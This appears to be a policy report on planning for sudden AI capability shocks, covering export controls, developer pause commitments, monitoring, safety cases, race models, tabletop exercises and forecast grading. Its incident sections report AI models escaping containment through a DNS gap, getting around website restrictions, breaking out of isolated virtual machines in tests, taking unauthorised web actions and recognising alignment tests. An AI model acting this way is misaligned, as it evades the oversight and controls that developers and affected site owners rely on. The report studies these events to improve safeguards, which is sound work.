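Export limits are meant to keep advanced chips, model weights or access to a model away from rivals. Chip limits work slowly, but they can leave a thief with too little computing power to exploit a stolen model fully. Access limits can take effect within hours, as they did in June, but their legal basis is weaker. A foreign customer who uses a model on an American server never receives its weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered such use.

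Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Even if they are right, holding a rival back by, say, four months may be worthwhile if defenders use that time to repair the flaws a new model can exploit. The delay achieves much less if defenders can't use the model either. Rasser adds that customers who fear another sudden cut-off may choose Chinese models.

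#### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence by sabotage. If one state tried to gain lasting dominance through superintelligence, rivals could disrupt its project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by attacking its data centres. Each side would expect this and hold back. The paper compares the arrangement to nuclear deterrence and calls it "mutual assured AI malfunction". States would need to know what their rivals were building and make clear what would provoke an attack. Placing data centres far from cities would limit the harm if deterrence failed. (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025) discuss the paper in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*.)

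Critics answer that a nuclear launch is visible, whereas an intelligence explosion on existing chips might look like ordinary work from outside. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival's intelligence explosion has begun, and that spies would report one 80% of the time if it had begun and 10% of the time if it had not. A report would then have a 47% chance of being true, so a state that attacked on this evidence would be wrong more often than right. Supporters can reply that the first steps would be covert and limited, so a mistaken attack would delay a training run rather than start a war. But the victim decides how to retaliate, and may not know how limited the attack was meant to be. Agreed inspections would reduce the danger for both sides.

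### What remains in a fast take-off

A slow take-off would leave time to negotiate a treaty or debate state control. In the accelerating case described earlier, officials have 4.5 months between the first clear sign and the arrival of dangerous models. Under the deployability gate, applied here to law and diplomacy, any option that takes longer than the warning period to create is unavailable unless the government has already prepared it.

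| Option | A guide to the time needed | Still possible in 4.5 months without preparation? |
|---|---|---|
| Export order | One day after Amazon's complaint in June 2026 | Yes, under existing law |
| Shutdown law | Congress had not passed one four months after the July bill | Unlikely |
| Crisis line | Ten months after the Cuban missile crisis | Only an improvised one |
| Treaty | Five months for a duty to warn of nuclear accidents after Chernobyl | Unlikely |
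| State control | Truman's seizure lasted less than two months in court | Mainly with the developer's consent |
| Sabotage | Depends on access that spies already have | Perhaps |

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* confirms that neither the federal shutdown proposals nor California's had become law by 23 November 2026. A government caught by surprise that month could have used export orders and perhaps sabotage, which can do great damage if officials misread the evidence. Preparing the other options would give it more and safer choices.

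A shutdown law with strict time limits, an office that can act on incident reports and a crisis line to Beijing would all help after an accident, even if take-off never happened. The legal institute LawAI similarly argues for measures that raise safety without hindering innovation much, an approach it calls "radical optionality". State control and sabotage are not measures of this kind, but a government can study their legal limits and likely consequences in advance without committing itself to either. Leaders who have seen that work are less likely to use them in the first week of a crisis.

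## Choosing what developers should do before and after a shock

A developer can usually act before any government. It holds the evidence and controls the computers, so it can stop a training run while officials are still working out who is responsible. But it also loses the most by stopping, and its rivals may carry on.

### Five possible responses

| Response | Main cost | What it protects against |
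|---|---|---|
| Continue and repair the fault | Little at first | Losing ground to rivals |
| Restrict use | Staff or customers lose a useful model | Further harm from a model that already exists |
| Delay release | Lost sales and user feedback | Misuse by outsiders |
| Pause training | Lost progress, idle chips | A stronger model arriving before the safeguards do |
| Share information | Lawsuits, embarrassment, lost secrets | The same failure at another company |

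What developers should do depends on where the danger comes from. Delaying a release does not stop a model from misbehaving inside the company, and pausing training does not recover stolen weights. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that called for restricting use. When staff tried a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

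Information loses value if it arrives late. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website in June and that the authorities did not hear of it until September.

### If-then commitments

In a crisis, a developer has strong reasons to persuade itself that continuing is safe. It can decide what to do beforehand by making an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a specific measure if a specific capability or event is observed. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, recommended this approach. Developers would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific measures at each one, and be prepared to pause if those measures were not in place.

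A complete commitment has five parts. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 shows how each works.

| Part | Question | OpenAI and Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which capability is too dangerous without new safeguards? | "Critical" cyber capability: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance |
| Measurement | How will the company know? | Cybersecurity evaluations |
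| Trigger | Which result requires action? | A finding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical |
| Measure | What must the company do? | Use its strictest security and monitor all of Astra's work with tools |
| Verification | Who checks that it did so? | Mainly an internal advisory group and a board committee |

What a developer should do depends on the model's capability level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. The company had begun applying the stricter rules 25 days earlier because it suspected this.

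A model that can recognise a test is difficult to measure. METR researchers compared 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) with 36 tests of capability. According to METR's *Notes*, recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the test environment looks fake. A model that behaves well only when it notices an alignment test could pass and still be dangerous.

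Some thresholds depend on how far AI has taken over AI research. To measure this, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes tracking 14 quantities, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. The paper suggests interpreting these together. For example, more high-stakes decisions by AI would be a greater concern if staff were also finding more defects in its work.

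The wording of a commitment can leave a company a lot of discretion. Whether a risk has been "sufficiently" reduced is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI's leaders may reject the advisory group's recommendations. Companies can also rewrite their policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Some revisions are sensible, since a threshold written in 2023 may not suit the models of 2026. But a threshold is not really a commitment if the company changes it just as its model reaches it. The outside auditors promised under the White House accord could help if they saw the test results and checked that the measures were in force.

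### How often to test

Suppose a developer decides that a model with a time horizon of 100 hours needs much stronger security, which takes two months to install. If the developer waits to start installing it until a test shows 100 hours, the model will be too capable for its safeguards for at least two months. The developer therefore has to start when tests show a time horizon below 100 hours.

In the worst case, a model is just below the trigger at one test. It then keeps improving until the next test and for two more months while the company installs the safeguards. If capabilities double every 3.6 months, the highest safe trigger depends on the testing interval as follows.

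| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 21 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 38 hours |
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 56 hours |

The company can also start from a trigger and work out how often to test. With a trigger of 50 hours, it has one doubling, or 3.6 months, before the model reaches the threshold. Installing the safeguards takes two months, which leaves 1.6 months, so the company has to test about every seven weeks. Testing less often requires a lower trigger, which means the company pays for the safeguards earlier.

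These figures assume smooth growth. Suppose a test on 1 March gives a horizon of 45 hours, and a month later the company finishes a model with a horizon of 110 hours, about the same proportional gain as from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The next test is due in the third week of April, so staff could use a model above the threshold for more than two weeks before anybody tested it.

A company can allow for some jumps in capability. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon about 1.5 times as long as a 3.6-month doubling time would have predicted from Opus 4.5. If a model just missed the 50-hour trigger and a similar jump followed, horizons would reach 100 hours in about six weeks. Installing the safeguards takes longer than that, so even daily tests would not leave enough time. The company would have to lower the trigger to about 33 hours or prepare the safeguards in advance.

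A developer should also test every new model before anyone uses it, and test unfinished versions during long training runs. Early safety policies tied some tests to effective compute, at every fourfold increase for Anthropic and every doubling for OpenAI. Scheduled tests are then only a backup. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, but must also revise them if further training changes what a model can do. The requirement to revise after further training matters more, since time horizons would more than triple in six months. Chan and Padarath's team add that automated research could make each new model a larger jump than today's, which would make a fixed schedule even less reliable.

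### Removing a dangerous capability before release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't restrict access or add monitoring later, so it has to build safeguards into the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists two ways to limit what a model can do: filtering the training data, and "unlearning", which removes particular knowledge after training.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the gain. But the model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter in an attack that needs many steps to succeed.

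Filtering makes the model less useful to defenders, who need many of the same skills to find and repair flaws. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough hacking material and computing power can also undo the filtering by training the model on what Moonshot left out. Filtering is therefore best seen as a way to make misuse harder and gain some time.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold.

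During this time the company strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The investigators also read the model's written reasoning, although Fortune (2026) notes that this does not always describe the model's goals accurately.

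On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot reports that it also abandoned the training of the model involved and planned a new run.

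OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the resulting system. Models now pass through three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains how the safeguards differ:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, inside isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
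| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment tests, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | The same, plus investigation of suspicious users |

Training takes place offline in the first stage. The second stage is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, staff messages and the company's own code. A system called Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. It does this where the model runs, so it doesn't depend on researchers writing a stop function into their experiments. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

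The evidence on how well these practices work is mixed. The August measures did not prevent the September escape, but OpenAI detected it in 15 minutes, compared with the eight days it had needed to find the first evidence of the July break-in. These are only two incidents, and they differed greatly in scale. The weak point in September was stopping the run, which Control Room addresses directly. But its 35 seconds are counted only from when someone decides to stop the run. If an alert takes 30 minutes and the decision another 30, a model could still act for an hour.

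The new isolation also has flaws. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company set its strongest models to attack the isolation, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Finding these flaws in a deliberate test is much better than finding them in an incident, but the results also suggest that stronger models will find more.

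### Anthropic's restrictions

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026 and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its systems. Teams had to meet security targets before they could return to their old jobs. Anthropic also built a classifier that detects attempts to escape from a test, blocks them before they take effect and alerts a person.

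In October, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The suspension protects website owners from models under test, but it does not cover Claude's work for customers or for staff, where some of the unintended actions had occurred.

The suspension may also make the tests less informative. A copy of the internet lacks many of the real one's oddities, and models already recognise some tests because the test environment looks fake. A developer could reduce this problem by replaying recorded websites or allowing access to a few sites whose owners have agreed.

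### Safety cases

A list of safeguards does not show that they are good enough together. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) propose borrowing the safety case from aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September escape, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it treated full safety cases as an aspiration.

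Suppose the main claim is that a model cannot do serious harm during training. That claim might depend on three smaller ones: the model cannot reach the internet, monitors would notice if it did, and staff could then stop it quickly. Each needs its own evidence. To test the last one, the company could stage an escape and time the shutdown. A realistic drill before September would probably have shown that the automatic shutdown did not work.

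METR has written something similar for a monitor that blocks dangerous actions. It sets out the claims that must hold, the evidence for each and the remaining gaps. The gaps are the most useful part for a reviewer. A company that writes its own safety case will tend to look for evidence that supports it, so somebody else should be paid to look for flaws in it. OpenAI also doubts that safety cases can be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new generation of models can behave in unfamiliar ways.

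### What a pause costs

The September pause lasted 11 days, about a tenth of a 3.6-month doubling time. Without it, the time horizon of OpenAI's best model might have been 7% longer (2 to the power of 0.1 is 1.07). For a model with a 27-hour horizon, that is about two hours.

| Length of pause | Growth in time horizon forgone | What remains of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 7% | 2.6 months |
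| Two weeks | 9% | 2.5 months |
| Three months | 78% | Nothing |

A company three months ahead could therefore take the 11-day pause and keep most of its lead, but a three-month pause would let a rival that kept its pace catch up.

The table assumes that all progress stops during a pause and then resumes at the old rate. In August, much of OpenAI's other research continued, so the loss from the two-week pause alone may have been less than 9%. But the full response caused a larger loss than the pause, because the largest run stayed on hold and many other projects had to wait. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The September figure also leaves out the training run that the company abandoned.

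Permanent safeguards can slow a developer more than a pause does. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 83% of computing power for the work itself. If progress slowed in proportion, the company would lose two months of progress every year, more than five times the loss from the September pause. The true loss is probably smaller, because only part of the company's computing power goes to monitored work and research does not slow in proportion to computing power. Even so, it may be larger than the loss from a pause, and a debate that considers only pauses would leave it out.

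The same 11-day pause would matter far more during a take-off. With median inputs, software efficiency in Forethought's model first doubles in about 11 days, so a developer that paused would forgo an entire doubling. The pause could also have a larger benefit, because the next AI model might be much more dangerous than the current one.

### Pausing in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how much safety work to do. More safety work makes its AI less likely to cause a disaster but slows the team down. A disaster is equally bad for everyone, and a team's "enmity" measures how much it minds a rival winning safely. At 0, the team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

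Suppose two teams know each other's position and one is three months ahead. Each month of safety work removes a tenth of the original risk, so ten months would remove all of it. Each team values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 0.4 and a disaster at 0. Enmity is the difference between the first two values, 0.6.

| Leader's safety work | Follower's payoff if it accepts second place | Follower's payoff if it overtakes | Risk of disaster |
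|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | At most 0.20 | 50% |
| 6 months | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | Almost 0.30 | About 70% |

If the leader does five months of safety work, the follower can win only by doing less than two, and it gains nothing by trying. If the leader does six, the follower can win by doing slightly less than three. This is a clear argument against one team pausing alone, because the leader's extra month of caution raises the risk from 50% to about 70% by letting the less careful team build the AI.

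In the model, the number of months the leader can safely spend is its lead divided by the enmity, here 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5. Either a six-month lead or an enmity of 0.3 would allow the full ten months. Developers can try to reduce enmity by sharing benefits or agreeing to help whoever is ahead. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI first.

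The model also shows that risk can rise when teams know each other's positions. Suppose each of two teams is equally likely to start anywhere within a ten-month range, and enmity is 0.5. If neither team knows its own or its rival's position, both do the full safety work and the risk is zero. If both positions are public, the average risk is 42%. Teams that know they are close have a reason to cut safety work, while a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead may spoil a likely win by cutting it. OpenAI published its pretraining losses partly to create a common measure of progress, which could raise risk in the same way. Information about rivals' safety work is different because it lets them make an agreement and check that everyone keeps it.

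Real races differ from the model in ways that make a short pause safer. Several companies release strong models months apart, and a company that finishes second one month can still recover. A follower that relies on copying public methods may also slow down as it catches up, because there is less left to copy. The model also leaves out some consequences of carelessness, such as the lawsuits OpenAI faced after July.

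The events of August 2026 are a small test of whether rivals race ahead when one developer pauses. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded to OpenAI's pause by arguing that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training as well. OpenAI's closest rival did not simply race ahead, but it had its own incidents to deal with, so its response is weak evidence of what a rival without any would do.

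Companies could avoid the problem by slowing down together. The leading developers have signed a letter on "pacing" the frontier. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require developers to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed thresholds, starting with how well people can monitor a model. The plan does not yet define the thresholds or how to pass the checks, so it lacks the first parts of an if-then commitment.

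Competitors who agree to slow down also risk breaking competition law. TechSpot reports that public calls by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow development have helped prompt an antitrust suit. A government can remove much of the legal risk by requiring the pause or granting an exemption. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* accordingly calls for government measures alongside agreements between companies.

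Until such rules exist, a developer can base its promises to pause on how far ahead of its rivals it is. A company three months ahead might commit to pausing for up to a month after any serious escape, whatever its rivals do, and for longer if they pause too or a government orders it. It should leave a margin in case a rival is closer than it thinks, for example because of a theft it has not noticed.

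## Testing scenarios in exercises and against events

A developer may promise to pause after an escape, then discover during one that nobody knows who can give the order. A tabletop exercise, in which people make the decisions a scenario would require without touching real systems, can expose this problem beforehand. Planners can also test a scenario by comparing it with later events.

### How an exercise introduces a shock

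An exercise could test the capability jump of March 2028 described earlier, in which a developer finishes a model two years ahead of the trend. Organisers would reveal the jump through injects, which are pieces of news released at set times to the players who would receive them in reality. At ten o'clock the developer's head of research gets a card with surprising test results. At eleven the head of security gets a server log of a large transfer. The minister hears nothing until a journalist calls at noon. An observer records when each player learns of the jump, whom they tell and whose permission they think they need.

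| Part | In this exercise | A choice that would bias the result |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | The developer's managers, a minister, a rival company and a foreign intelligence service | Leaving out courts and cloud companies, which makes a shutdown look easy |
| Starting conditions | The developer is eight months ahead, and no shutdown law exists | Cutting the lead to one month, which makes a race look inevitable |
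| Injects | Each piece of news goes to one player | Telling everybody at once, which removes the detection delay |
| Referee's rules | Confirming a theft takes two weeks of game time | Letting a referee who expects disaster decide whether safeguards work |
| Turns | Half an hour of play for each month | Announcing the last turn, which encourages gambles |
| Debrief | Players compare what they knew and when | Letting the sponsor choose which lessons to record |

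Referees have great power over the result. In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise, the retired general Paul Van Riper led the opposing side and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. This let thousands of troops continue their training, but it made the American victory weak evidence for the plan. A referee can reduce the problem by writing down the odds before play. For example, the referee might give a shutdown order a 70% chance of reaching every copy of a model, roll dice to decide whether it does, and let the players dispute the 70% in the debrief.

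### The main exercises

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that grew out of research at the University of Cambridge, has one of the longest records. Teams play governments and AI companies, choose which technologies to develop, and can negotiate openly or act in secret. In a 2024 paper, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues drew lessons from 43 games played over four years. They found that races between teams were destabilising, and that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Poor cybersecurity or an unexpected crisis could also change the course of a game. The evidence comes from the experience of the people who ran the games, some of whom had also designed them, so it is better for suggesting problems than for measuring how common they are.

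In RAND's exercises on AI crises, players act as senior American national-security officials. Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND described in 2025, begins with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the players do not know at first who or what is responsible. The United States would need to deter a hostile state that was behind the attacks, but it might need that same state's help against an AI system that nobody controls. RAND's team concluded that the government needed faster ways to analyse such an attack, sturdier infrastructure, and channels to other governments that were already working before an attack began.

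The AI Futures Project's exercise starts when AI is close to taking over AI research. Players take roles such as the American President, the Chinese leadership and the head of the leading company, and one person plays the AI systems, whose goals may differ from their developers' goals. The group ran about 25 exercises before it published *AI 2027* and used them as one input to that scenario. The exercise is better evidence about what people might do if the scenario's dates were right. A dramatic ending does not independently support those dates, because the exercise assumes that a take-off is near.

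Kwa (2026) describes a smaller exercise at METR about ordinary work after a large gain in capability, with no crisis. For two hours, a manager and two researchers played themselves, with their real priorities, but pretended to have AI with a time horizon of about 200 hours. METR expected to have AI this capable in 12 to 18 months. Everyone else in the scenario still had February 2026 AI, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

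On checkable tasks that would take a person 40 hours, the AI succeeded 80% of the time. For messier tasks, Kwa, as gamemaster, decided how well the AI did. Each turn took 15 minutes and covered half a working day. The players met for five minutes, then spent ten minutes filling in a shared spreadsheet with what they and their AI agents were doing each hour. They played through two simulated days, then discussed them for 35 minutes.

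Most participants thought they had worked three to five times as fast as they would have with the AI of February 2026. Kwa warns that they may have been too optimistic about how much they would finish. If a 17-fold increase in the time horizon makes work three times as fast, each doubling of the horizon speeds it up by only about 31%.

The players found that agents carried out ideas almost as fast as people could describe them. People then spent their time choosing what to do, checking results and keeping track of several projects at once. They also had to plan ahead so the agents had long, well-defined tasks overnight. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, suggested that agents could shorten some of the waiting by predicting reviewers' comments before anybody sent out a draft.

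Kwa also sketched a future METR study of whether several AI agents can sabotage research together. In the sketch, the study takes about 42 days, although the agents work for only about eight hours. METR waits ten days for access to an unreleased model, and the developer later takes 14 days to review the findings. In a shock scenario, better AI alone would therefore not let an outside evaluator report quickly on a dangerous model. The evaluator and the developer would have to agree beforehand on faster access and review.

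### What exercises can and cannot show

Exercises are good for exposing unclear authority and missing information. In 2019 the American government ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about an influenza pandemic. Officials were unsure which agency was in charge, and states did not know whom to ask for equipment. Both problems returned with COVID-19 a few months later. One run can be enough to find such a fault. If the players acting as the minister and the AI developer each assume that the other will warn allied governments, somebody needs to decide who is responsible, even if other players would not make the same mistake.

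An exercise cannot show how likely its shock is, because the organisers chose the shock. Crimson Contagion, for example, did not show that a pandemic was coming. The frequency of outcomes is hardly more informative. If 30 of 40 games end in an arms race, the 75% describes how those players behaved under those rules. Real leaders would have more information and advice, and would face much higher stakes.

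Organisers can learn more by changing one condition and keeping the rest the same. They might give a crisis line to ten teams and withhold it from ten others. If six teams with the line avoid retaliation, compared with three without it, the line may have helped, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. A reliable comparison needs many more teams, and its result still applies only to the situation in the game.

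### The record of AI 2027

Comparing a scenario with events tests the assumptions that an exercise takes for granted. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has few forecasts whose outcomes are now known. AI 2027 is useful here because it gives numbers and dates for much of its story.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. If a quantity takes 12 months to reach a level it reaches in 6 months in the scenario, the real pace is 50%. They averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave a pace of about 65%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the figure to between 70% and 90%.

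| Prediction in AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|
| In mid-2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and few people use them as personal assistants | Broadly correct |
| A score of 85% on a leading coding benchmark by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI earned about $20 billion |
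| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors | The top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
| In mid-2026, China's best models are about six months behind | About seven months on the ECI |
| In mid-2026, China merges its AI projects under state direction | No sign of it by August |
| By mid-2026, the leader can keep out criminal syndicates (SL3) | Probably not, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was secure against current AI agents |

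The scenario did well on the general course of AI products and revenue, but worse on governments and security. This is a reason for caution in borrowing its shocks, because the theft and the race both depend on how it portrays governments and security. Its largest numerical miss was in how important the public considers AI. The survey its authors had chosen showed no increase, although they think the subject has become much more prominent.

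The overall score depends on how the graders average and which baseline they use. If every prediction counts equally, the February figure rises from 65% to 75%, and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate advanced at 104% of the pace of a central path in the authors' 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. The August score also left out some older predictions, so the change of list may explain part of the apparent improvement.

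The graders convert the pace of progress into dates by lengthening the scenario's timeline in proportion. AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, and its take-off begins about 21 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start of the take-off to late 2027. The end moves from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then delayed the take-off further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

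A shock such as the theft of a model either happens or doesn't, so it can't be judged by comparing the pace of events with the scenario's timeline. A writer can instead give the event a probability and a deadline and use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives a theft by the end of 2027 a 30% chance scores 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. One score means little, but an average over dozens of events shows whether the forecasts were better than saying 50% each time.

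The authors also had an interest in the result and chose what to count. Outsiders can limit this problem by fixing the rules in advance. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts and specifies what evidence would reverse each verdict. It finds three predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open models would fade), and the rest open or too early to judge.

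### How the authors' dates moved

The title of AI 2027 misled many readers. When it appeared, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for general AI to arrive, but their median estimates were later. For example, someone who gives 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029 has 2027 as the most likely year but 2029 as the median, because that is when the running total first passes 50%.

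The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025. After the group released a new model in December, newspapers reported the change with what *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* describes as substantial errors. The dates moved earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the August update give median dates for automated coding, the point at which AI can replace a leading company's programmers.

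| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the two forecasters shortened their estimates of how long time horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought automated coding would require, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August the group was also extrapolating revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, and all three methods produced similar dates. The August forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The earlier ones did not assume this consistently, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.

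The largest revision came on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. They used it to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of AI 2027 on this one measure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance.

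A surprise of that size is a reason to distrust a model, but how much to distrust it depends on the alternatives. If a planner had put 20% on a faster model under which the same result had a 40% chance, and 80% on one under which it had a 4% chance, the weight on the faster model should rise to 71%. This assumes the speed-up is real.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI caused most of the speedup in Anthropic's progress. Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, and if that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast even without extra help from AI. Informal polls at Anthropic had put the gain in researchers' speed as high as 12 times. But the median researcher at OpenAI would give up only 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the newest AI instead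 of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a gain of about 1.3 times. Tadepalli adds that METR studied only AI research, so its assessment cannot show that AI will soon surpass experts in fields where data are harder to collect.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it collapses when nothing decisive happens in 2027. This is sound advice for planners, who cannot rewrite a national plan every time a forecaster changes a date but can decide in advance which observations would make them revise it. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such observations: AI completing several-week software projects without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

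### Improbable stories

Earlier examples showed how quickly a story becomes unlikely as it gains steps. Suppose a story has six: a developer's model jumps ahead, its security lags, a rival state steals the weights, the developer notices, its government retaliates, and both sides drop their safety tests. If each step independently has an 80% chance, the whole story has a 26% chance.

The steps of a story are seldom independent, and a common cause can make the whole story much more likely. Suppose a story has six steps and there is a 75% chance that AI progress is fast. If it is fast, each step has a 95% chance, and if it is slow, each has a 35% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the complete story now has a 55% chance. Dependence between steps can also make the story less likely. If a theft frightens both governments into talks, they are less likely to drop their safety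 tests. With six steps at 80% each, the chance of all six could be anything from 0% to 80%, so the writer has to estimate each step assuming the earlier ones have happened.

In Filan's *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland describes the opposite mistake, choosing the most likely event at every point. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is that it doesn't happen, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month therefore describes an unusually quiet two years. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably contains too few surprises for this reason, though he notes that each added surprise would have given critics another implausible detail to attack.

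An improbable scenario can still be useful if its lessons apply to many others. A developer might first lose its weights through a bribed employee, a hacked supplier, a careless upload or a partner's leak. If each has a 10% chance of being the first cause, the chance of a loss is 40%, even though any detailed story about one of them is unlikely. A plan for finding and shutting down unauthorised copies would help in all four cases.

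Writing a scenario can also expose a missing plan. Lifland says the team tried for a while to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the alignment problem during a pause of two or three months. They had trouble finding a realistic one, because a longer pause required political assumptions they could not make plausible. Their difficulty shows where planners need better options, though it does not prove that no such ending exists.

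### Signs of a weak shock scenario

A reader can check a shock scenario for five common faults without knowing whether its forecasts will come true.

| Fault | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| A single path | Change one important decision and see whether the story can go anywhere else |
| No detection delay | Ask who knows about the shock after a day, a week and a month |
| No political response | Look for what governments, courts and voters do in the following months |
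| A shock timed to suit the conclusion | Move it six months in either direction and see whether the conclusion survives |
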